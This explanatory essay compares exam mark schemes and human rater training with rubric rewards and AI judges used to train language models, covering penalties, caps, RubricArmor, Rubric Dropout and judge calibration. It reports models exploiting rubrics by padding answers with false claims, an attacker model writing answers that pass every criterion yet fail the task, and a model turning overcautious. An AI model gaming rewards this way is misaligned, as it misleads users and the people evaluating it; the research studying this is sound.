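AQA's *A-level Chemistry 7405/1 Paper 1 Inorganic and Physical Chemistry Mark scheme* (2025) sums up its rule for lists as "right + wrong = wrong". The rule applies when a question asks for a set number of answers and the candidate gives more. Each wrong answer then cancels a right one. For a question that asks for two answers and offers two marks, the results include:

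| Right answers | Wrong answers | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

The question asked for two answers, so a candidate with one right and one wrong answer keeps the mark. Adding a third answer never helps, because the mark stays at 1 if that answer is right and falls to 0 if it is wrong.

The rule penalises extra answers only when they are wrong. In an example from AQA's *GCSE Combined Science* (2023), a pupil who names cobalt, nickel and "nail" as magnetic materials gets both marks, while a pupil who names iron, steel and tin gets only one.

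Other boards handle extra answers differently. Under OCR's *Mark scheme breadth in biology*, examiners mark only the required number of answers, in the order written, and ignore the rest, on the assumption that the candidate is trying to "hedge their bets". Under Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, the rule varies case by case, with "NOT" used in the mark scheme when a wrong answer cancels a right one and "IGNORE" when the examiner should disregard it.

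The AQA combined science mark scheme is more lenient with longer answers. Examiners ignore irrelevant points but cannot give full marks if a wrong statement contradicts a correct one. As worded, the limit on full marks does not cover an invented fact that contradicts nothing else in the answer.

### Rescoring the padded answer

The padded answer about removing a tick scored 9 and the short, accurate one scored 6. If each of the padded answer's four false claims cancels a mark, its score falls to 5, below the short answer's. AQA wouldn't apply its list rule here, since the question doesn't ask for a set number of points, but a developer can use the same principle.

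Deducting points for each false claim means that those after the first also lower the score. The short answer still doesn't always score higher, because the padded answer would get 7 if it had only two false claims.

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model needs to be before it adds a detail. Suppose a detail earns 1 mark if true and loses c marks if false, and the chance that it is true is p. Adding it raises the expected score if

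p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 mark, the model gains by adding any detail that is more than 50% likely to be true. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%, which may be more suitable for medical advice. These figures assume that the judge detects every false claim. If it detects only half of them, a penalty of 1 works like a penalty of 0.5, and the threshold drops to 33%.

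### When penalties discourage answers

Penalties can also stop people from giving answers they should give. Until 2016, the College Board deducted a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer to the SAT's five-option questions. On average, a blind guess gained nothing, but a candidate who could rule out even one option would gain by guessing.

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT history tests and varied the penalty for wrong answers. When there was no penalty, everyone answered every question. When she introduced a small penalty and presented the test as an SAT, women skipped more questions than men, although both groups knew the material equally well. People who skipped questions did worse than others with the same knowledge, so the penalty made the scores partly a measure of willingness to take risks.

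AQA's list rule avoids some of this harm because it never penalises a candidate for attempting the number of answers requested. An exam board can be this lenient because a wrong guess about magnetic materials hurts nobody. A developer has more reason to penalise even the first false claim, because a chatbot's wrong guess about a tick might hurt someone.

Models can also become too cautious. One model said less when it was rewarded only for avoiding unsupported claims, so a scoring rule that penalises errors also needs to reward coverage.

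### Negative criteria

Besides mixing positive and negative weights, as in the tick rubric, Rao and Callison-Burch allow rubrics that contain only negative criteria. The score then starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the penalties:

score = 1 − (weight of the faults found ÷ total weight of all listed faults)

Suppose a rubric penalises two faults, advising the reader to smother a tick (weight 4) and inventing a statistic (weight 1). An answer that recommends covering the tick in petroleum jelly has only the first fault, so it scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. A blank reply has neither fault and scores 1, so such a rubric is suitable as a safety check but not as the whole reward.

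When a rubric has both kinds of criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch's scores can't go below 0, as with AQA's marks. This only makes an exam more lenient, but in training, an answer with two serious faults and one with five can both score 0, so the algorithm gets no signal to favour the first.

Negative criteria take work to write and, like the filters in e-rater, catch only faults that someone has anticipated. Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, describe RIFL, a method that penalises known faults by adding the same negative criteria to every rubric. This spreads the work over many questions, but a shared set of criteria can't list every false statement about ticks.

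Penalties seem to work better when they apply to any false or unnecessary sentence in an answer, as in the more successful of the rewards that Ryu and colleagues tried. But the judge then has to check every sentence.

### Caps and required conditions

Exam boards also limit how many marks one kind of point can earn. For a question about microscopes, AQA's *A-level Biology 7402/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2025) lists five points that can earn credit but allows at most four marks. No more than two of those marks can come from the three points about optical microscopes. A candidate therefore can't make up for ignoring one kind of microscope by writing more about the other.

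A medical rubric from Yang and colleagues' training data shows what can happen without such a limit. The question asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A good short answer might be "It is most common between the ages of 1 and 4. The peak is at 2 to 3 years." By the rubric's wording, this meets about five of the 16 criteria. Three others all concern how rare the injury becomes in older children, and one of them requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit". Another asks for a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two criteria call for a brief, focused answer, but the other 14 reward adding something.

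A developer could allow at most one mark in total for the three criteria about older children. That would remove the extra reward for repeating the fact, but the rubric would still require anatomy that the user didn't ask about.

A cap can also stop minor points from making up for a serious mistake. Suppose an answer about ticks earns 9 marks but makes the serious mistake of recommending petroleum jelly. A 4-mark penalty would reduce its score to 5, but the answer could regain those marks by making more minor points. If answers with that mistake are capped at 3, extra points can't raise the score above 3.

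Required conditions are narrower rules that make credit for one part of an answer depend on another. In a GCSE question about testing for acid, a candidate gets the mark for the colour change only after earning the mark for naming an indicator. A rubric for answers about removing a tick could similarly withhold credit for aftercare advice unless the removal method is safe.

Both rules make the score depend heavily on a single verdict. If the judge wrongly decides that one of 20 safe answers recommends petroleum jelly, that answer's score might drop from 9 to 3. Caps can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. If all 16 of its answers to a question recommend petroleum jelly and hit the cap, they get the same score, and the training algorithm can't favour the better ones.

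### An overall judgement as a check

For long chemistry answers, AQA examiners choose a level based on overall quality instead of adding up points. AQA tells them in the mark scheme not to "pick holes" in small parts of an answer that are weaker than the rest. The list of expected content is only a guide, and examiners must credit other valid points.

An AI developer can use a similar judgement alongside the rubric. If the rubric score rises during training but judges without the rubric prefer the original model, as happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, the developer can stop training or examine the rubric.

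The overall judge's verdict should probably not count towards the reward. If it did, training would reinforce whatever that judge scores highly, including headings or confident language if they raise its scores. Cost is another reason to use it sparingly. Yang and colleagues ran their stronger judge only once every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much as the one they used for training. That judge still followed a checklist, so it could detect undeserved credit but would have missed faults that no criterion covers.

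### RubricArmor: attacking the rubric first

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. A separate model scores the answer with the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
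3. A quality judge, which never sees the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The scoring model marks the answer again, and a reviewing model checks that the useful criteria have survived. The software keeps the new rubric only if it passes this review and the bad answer now fails at least one criterion.

The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that named Paris but put it in Asia got full marks until the repair added another factual check.

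The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They counted how often the better answer scored higher, with half credit for ties:

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy on nine test sets |
|---|---|
| Written once, with no revision | 70.1% |
| Revised after the attacker only described possible faults | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers with no deliberate faults | 72.8% |
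| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing out a bad answer and confirming that it was bad helped much more than asking a model to criticise its own rubric, which helped little. The rubrics also stayed short. On JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

Some of the improvement may instead have come from the model having another chance in each round to work out the right answer. JudgeBench uses questions with objectively correct answers, and RubricArmor's criteria state the facts needed to check them. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with the stronger GLM-5.1. With GLM-5.1, accuracy rose more on a test of subtle failures to follow instructions, from 72.6% to 78.0%.

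The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 questions from real users. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For the smallest model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. Because this measure controls for length, the result suggests that longer answers don't explain the gain. But the researchers didn't track a stronger judge's scores during training, so they can't say whether the models would eventually have learned to exploit the new rubrics too.

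RubricArmor repairs only the rubric gaps that its attacker finds and its quality judge detects. One language model plays both roles, so it may accept a false claim that it treats as true. RubricArmor would also miss the padded tick answer, because an attack counts only if it gets full marks, and that answer fails the correctness criterion and gets 9 out of 10.

Even a successful repair may lower the bad answer's score only slightly, because the answer has to fail just one criterion, which makes little difference on a long list. Rubrics in the medical data used to test Rubric Dropout average about 30 criteria.

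### Rubric Dropout: changing which criteria count

Rubric Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged but, at each training step, omits a random share of a question's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to the question are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

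The idea is that a trick which satisfies one criterion will earn a reward only some of the time. Before the algorithm standardises the scores, leaving out a fraction f of the criteria has this effect on an answer's lead over the group average:

average lead = (1 − f) × original lead

variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²

The variance formula assumes that the software drops each criterion independently. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points. The first gets its whole lead from one heavily weighted criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the algorithm's signal to repeat the first is less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven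 explanation of their results.

The padded tick answer would usually still win under dropout, because its lead comes from four separate criteria. If the software keeps a random five of the ten criteria, the padded answer beats the short one in 82% of the possible selections, ties in 16% and loses in 2%. Dropout makes it harder to gain from a single trick, but it doesn't stop a rubric from rewarding padding on several criteria.

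Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on medical and science questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest, with 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

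The late averages cover steps 400 to 600, after the scores had started to fall. Dropout reduced the fall but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The gap persisted with longer training. Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria was worse than leaving out none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

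The best scores with and without dropout hardly differed, especially in medicine, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain little from dropout. It is more useful to someone who can't run regular checks with a stronger judge.

The medical gains are also uncertain. The researchers trained most versions only once, but they trained the medium-sized medical model twice with half the criteria left out. Its late average was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% when all the criteria were used. A difference of 3 points can therefore arise by chance, and the largest model gained less than that in medicine. That model's gain of 7 points in science is more convincing.

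A variant called Block Dropout deals with criteria that repeat one another, such as the three about nursemaid's elbow in older children. If the software drops each criterion independently with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight, and any that remains still rewards the same fact. Block Dropout instead groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the fact goes unrewarded about half the time. AQA's limit on marks for optical microscopes also treats related points as a group, but it permanently reduces their total value.

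Block Dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point difference comes from the medical model, which the researchers trained twice with each method. In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

### Showing students the criteria

Dropout keeps a model from relying on any one criterion, and the model never sees the rubric, but teachers often hand out the rubric before pupils start writing. *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (Heidi Goodrich Andrade, 2001) reported an experiment in which some eighth-graders received rubrics for three essays and others wrote the same essays without them. The pupils with rubrics scored significantly higher on only one of the three. However, a later meta-analysis, *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and Self-Efficacy* (Panadero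 and colleagues, 2023), found an average gain in performance of 0.45 standard deviations.

Such gains don't settle Linda Mabry's worry that pupils will write to the rubric. If the same rubric guides the writing and scores it, a narrower essay can look better. A fairer test would also have readers judge the work without the rubric. Pupils might do better on that test than the medical model did, because a teacher can explain why a criterion matters, whereas the model received only scores.

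Hiding the criteria can itself encourage padding. A pupil who knows that a question requires two magnetic materials can stop after naming two, but one who doesn't know what will count has a reason to write down everything. A model in training doesn't know what will count either, except where items such as "well-organized" recur so often that it can learn them from its scores. Dropout does little to change this, because the full list stays the same and covering all of it remains the safest strategy.

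Exam boards publish their mark schemes but change the details with each paper. AQA warns teachers not to assume that next year's scheme will be the same, because only the principles stay constant. Candidates can therefore learn that a wrong extra answer cancels a right one, but they can't memorise the points that will earn marks.

Some AI developers also change the criteria as the model improves. Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of the rubric, which is a reason to update it. They also warn that when the rubric and the model influence each other, the criteria can drift from their original purpose. A developer could reduce that risk by following AQA, which keeps the penalty for false claims fixed and changes only which facts earn credit.

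## Training, calibrating and monitoring raters

Penalties and caps treat candidates alike only if every rater applies them the same way, which is hard to achieve in a large programme. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE and each wrote two essays, so ETS had more than 1.3 million essays to score. According to *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), a testing programme has to recruit qualified raters, teach them the rubric, certify that they can use it, monitor their scoring and retrain them if necessary.

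Details vary between programmes, but for a new essay question the steps are usually something like this:

1. Experienced raters score a sample of real essays and discuss their disagreements. Essays on which they reach firm agreement become anchor responses, with several for each score.
2. New raters study the anchors and the reasons for their scores. They then score practice essays and compare their scores with the agreed ones.
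3. The new raters take a qualifying test on essays they haven't seen. Only those who match the agreed scores often enough can start work.
4. During live scoring, supervisors mix in check essays with known scores. The raters can't tell these from the rest.
5. A second rater scores some or all of the essays independently. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, a senior rater decides, which is called adjudication.

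Each step has a rough counterpart for an AI judge:

| Human raters | AI judge |
|---|---|
| Anchor responses and practice | Worked examples in the prompt, or further training on scored answers |
| Qualifying test | Comparison with human scores before use |
| Retraining a rater who is too harsh | Adjusting the judge's scores statistically |
| Hidden check essays | Rescoring the same essays whenever the judge may have changed |
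| Second rater and adjudication | A panel of judges, or another judge for uncertain cases |

### What training changes in people

In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of an English placement examination at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before and after training, they scored overlapping selections from 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language.

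Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Afterwards the two groups were more alike and most raters were more consistent, but they still differed significantly in severity. Cushing Weigle had found the same pattern in a 1994 study. Eckes cites other research in which differences in severity remained after training, and one study in which they lasted three years.

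Consistency is still useful because it lets the programme correct for severity. If a rater always scores one point too low, the programme can add a point. A fixed adjustment does not work for a rater who is harsh on one essay and lenient on the next.

AI judges often have this consistency without any training. In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 judges, nine needed only one score per essay to reach a reliability of 0.80 across repeated scorings of the Portuguese essays, and the other three needed two. The essays varied widely in quality, which raises reliability. But like Cushing Weigle's trained raters, the judges still differed greatly in severity.

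### Why warning raters about halo can make them less accurate

Most experiments on types of rater training come from workplace psychology, where the raters assess employees instead of essays. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed four types:

- Rater error training describes faults such as halo and leniency and tells raters to avoid them.
- Performance dimension training explains the qualities on the rating form.
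- Behavioural observation training teaches raters to watch closely and remember what they saw.
- Frame-of-reference training gives raters examples to practise on, then tells them the correct ratings and the reasons.

The last type is the closest to training with anchor responses, and it has the best evidence. Woehr and Huffcutt estimated that it improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the estimate with more than four times as many studies and found a smaller but still substantial gain of 0.50.

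Error training has a worse record. It usually reduces halo, and for decades researchers assumed that this made ratings more accurate. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, describes two experiments that tested this assumption. In Borman's 1975 experiment, halo fell but the validity of the ratings showed no clear change. In Bernardin and Pence's 1980 experiment, accuracy fell.

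The likely reason is that raters are told closely matching scores are a sign of halo, so they get into the habit of making their scores match less. Suppose an essay deserves 5 for ideas, 5 for organisation and 4 for grammar. A rater with a mild halo effect gives it 5, 5 and 5, which is one point off in total. After a warning about halo, she gives it 5, 4 and 3. Her scores now look more discriminating, but they are two points off because she has removed some of the true halo.

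*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested error training and accuracy training on 108 people. Error training reduced halo without improving accuracy, and people who received both kinds of training rated less accurately than those who received accuracy training alone. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies, found that the usual measures of halo, leniency and restricted range had an average correlation of only 0.05 with accuracy, which is a broader reason to doubt error training.

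Error training may do no harm when raters also learn the right standard. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that a programme combining all four types of training brought ratings of an employee's main tasks closer to experts' ratings than the separate programmes did. Their groups were small, with 15 to 19 students each in the first of two studies.

A prompt that tells an AI judge to keep the criteria separate, or to ignore length, is a form of error training. Most such warnings had little effect in the tests described earlier. The research on people suggests that even when a warning seems to work, for example by making the scores for ideas and grammar less alike, the developer still has to compare each score with careful human scores, because the warning may have removed a real similarity.

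### Worked examples in the prompt

An AI judge can get something like frame-of-reference training from scored examples in its prompt. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chemistry test, adding five marked answers raised the share of correct verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts but made 32 others wrong.

The 819 verdicts also came from only about 124 students' answers. If the examples made the judge more lenient about one kind of explanation, several verdicts on the same answer could change together, so the result is less certain than it would be with 819 independent verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore present the gain as a description of this test only. The trained model was much smaller but more accurate, and it had learned from about 1,000 marked answers. This suggests that five examples contain only a little of what a model can learn from the markers'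 decisions.

Chemistry criteria are mostly about whether an answer contains a certain point. Examples should matter more for graded criteria, where the rater has to know how good an answer must be to get a 4. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored essays by learners of English on five-level criteria, with a written description of each level but no example essays. Human raters put 36.3% of the scores in the top two levels, but none of the three judges put more than 4.2% there. The judges chose the correct level 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for a human rater checked against the others.

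One possible explanation is that the human raters followed conventions that aren't in the written level descriptions. For example, the top level for grammar describes native-like writing, and a model may apply that more literally than a teacher of English learners would. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this by giving the judges an example essay for each level, but haven't yet done so.

Examples may not be the only remedy. Perplexity's Decider, a model trained to choose among fixed answers, chose the correct level 51% of the time when given the same descriptions without examples. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why it did so much better.

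### A qualifying test for the judge

A fair pass mark for an AI judge is the performance of a second human rater. Sunkavalli applied this standard to the four sets of English essays, using the root-mean-square error. To calculate it, one squares the difference between each pair of scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. The scales differ in length, so these errors are comparable only within a row:

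| Essay set | Best AI judge's error | Difference between two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge passed on only one set, and Sunkavalli picked it after seeing the results, which favours the judges. Averaging several scores from the same judge would not have helped much, because most of a judge's error is the same each time it scores an essay. On the Portuguese essays, differences between repeated scores made up only 7.8% of the variance. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of that variation came from temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

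### Calibrating the scores

A programme would retrain a human rater who failed the qualifying test by being too harsh. With an AI judge, a developer can correct the scores instead. The developer needs some essays with human scores to serve as anchors, and has the judge score them too. The simplest correction, the mean offset, adds the average difference to every score:

adjusted score = judge's score + (human average − judge's average)

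A linear adjustment also corrects the spread, in case the judge bunches its scores together:

adjusted score = human average + (human standard deviation ÷ judge's standard deviation) × (judge's score − judge's average)

Suppose there are four anchor essays with scores out of 1,000. The human scores average 580, with a standard deviation of 134, and the judge's average 430, with a standard deviation of 67. The mean offset is then +150, and the linear adjustment doubles each score's distance from the average:

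| Essay | Human score | Judge's score | After mean offset | After linear adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 340 | 490 | 400 |
| B | 520 | 460 | 610 | 640 |
| C | 640 | 400 | 550 | 520 |
| D | 760 | 520 | 670 | 760 |

The root-mean-square error falls from 175 points to 90 with the mean offset and 85 with the linear adjustment. But the judge scores B higher than C, while the human rater scores C higher than B, and neither correction can change the judge's ordering. The linear adjustment increases the error on those two essays from 90 points to 120, because stretching the scale also widens the disagreement. With a pass mark of 600, the judge originally fails C and D wrongly. After either correction, it correctly passes D but still fails C, and it now wrongly passes B.

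Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Portuguese essays. Anchors came from one part of the collection, and the error, averaged over the judges, comes from 400 other essays:

| Correction | Anchor essays | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear adjustment | 100 | 154 |

Ten anchor essays gave more than three-quarters of the improvement that 100 gave. The difference between the mean offset and the linear adjustment is too small to show which is better. A more flexible method, which replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score of the same rank, did worse than both, with an error of 178. This method requires more estimates, so it fitted chance patterns in the 100 anchor essays.

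The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. Amazon's Nova Lite was the harshest of the cheap judges. Measured against human scores with a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. A mean offset based on 100 anchors cut the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so the judge still put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions alone.

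Some of that 26% could be mistakes in the practice websites' scores. Without a second set of human scores, we can't tell how much worse the judge was than another person.

A correction also applies only to the rubric it was estimated with. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Portuguese essays, the change in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations across judges. A developer who changes the rubric's format needs to score the anchors again.

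### When a new version changes the scores

Human raters can drift, becoming harsher or more lenient over time, so supervisors use hidden check essays and programmes often retrain experienced raters regularly. There is little evidence for the retraining. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of training for medical examiners, found no study of refresher courses, though many institutions require them.

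An AI judge doesn't get tired, but its provider can replace it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They followed no pattern a school could plan for, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of the changes may have come from the software around the models.

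If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, its average score would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even if the pupils wrote equally well. Recalibrating each version with 100 anchor essays removes almost all of this false decline on average. After any one recalibration, the remaining error would usually be no more than 13 points in either direction.

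The school first has to notice the change. Sunkavalli evaluated a simple check in which both versions score the same anchor essays and a statistical test shows whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, the check detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. False alarms occurred 4% to 6% of the time.

Scoring the same essays with both versions makes the check more sensitive, because differences in quality between essays cancel out. Suppose the change in score varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 50 points. The average change over 20 essays then has a standard error of 50 ÷ √20, or about 11 points. A shift of 133 points is 12 times the standard error and clearly detectable, but a shift of 19 is less than twice the standard error and could easily be chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points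 and the smaller shift becomes clear. In the audit, detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays.

Quadratically weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human scores, clearly changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had wrongly predicted that an update could change severity without changing agreement, so that a school watching only agreement would miss it. Watching kappa is still a weaker check, because with 20 essays it had only a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift.

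Comparing versions requires no human scores, only the old version's scores for the same essays. It helps to save these in advance, because a provider can withdraw a model. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the audit, and Sunkavalli noticed when it failed to score any of the 12 essays used for routine checks. The developer can reuse the same check essays because, unlike human raters, a judge with no memory of earlier calls can't recognise them. But the essays should stay private, because a later version might be trained on published essays and their scores. Cost need not be a barrier, since the audit's 110,571 calls cost about $460 in total.

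### Does a panel of judges work like double scoring?

A second reader is useful because she will probably make different mistakes from the first. Suppose three judges each get 20% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. Now suppose that half of each judge's mistakes are on answers that mislead all three. The vote is then wrong 13.1% of the time, and adding more judges with the same weakness could not bring that below 10%.

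Rao and Callison-Burch tested a panel made up of Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek on nine sets of answers with human judgements. The panel's verdict was the majority on yes-or-no criteria and the middle of the three scores on graded ones. Results for five of the sets, with the panel's figures based on almost the same answers as the others, were:

| Material | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
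| Essays by English learners | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| Chatbot replies, rated for general quality | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | 46.4% |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Chatbot replies about health | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| Chemistry answers | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | 78.2% |

The panel did not beat the best single judge on any of the nine sets. This comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the best judge using the same answers they tested the panel on. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best would get roughly average accuracy from the panel and avoid the risk of choosing the worst. But scoring a few dozen answers by hand might identify a better judge for less than the cost of running three.

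The judges' mistakes overlapped heavily. Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, and examined its 84 most confident mistakes on the graded sets. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50.3%, which is high because it allows for each judge's habits, such as avoiding top scores.

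Some of these may not be real mistakes. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 answers, so the judges may have chosen a defensible score. Rater disagreement can't explain the results on health answers, where the doctors had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident mistakes that Rao and Callison-Burch examined. The language models repeated Jev's mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated it in about 10.

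Shared mistakes also undermine adjudication. A testing programme sends an essay to a senior rater when two scores differ, but AI judges that make the same mistake agree, so nobody reviews the answer. On all seven graded sets, the judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human scores.

Another form of adjudication uses a cheap judge first and sends only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev as the first judge. Even when they chose the uncertainty cut-off with hindsight, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points above the best single judge's. But on seven of the nine sets, the method came close to the best language model's accuracy for less than half the cost.

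Calibration can correct harshness that all the judges on a panel share, but averaging their scores can't. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. Comparing the judges' scores with human-scored anchors reveals this shortfall.

A person may also make a better second rater than another model. ETS combines e-rater with human raters, and according to Zhang, the program's score counts towards the TOEFL result. A developer can't afford a human reader for every answer in a large evaluation, but people could score a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, since ordinary adjudication doesn't cover those.
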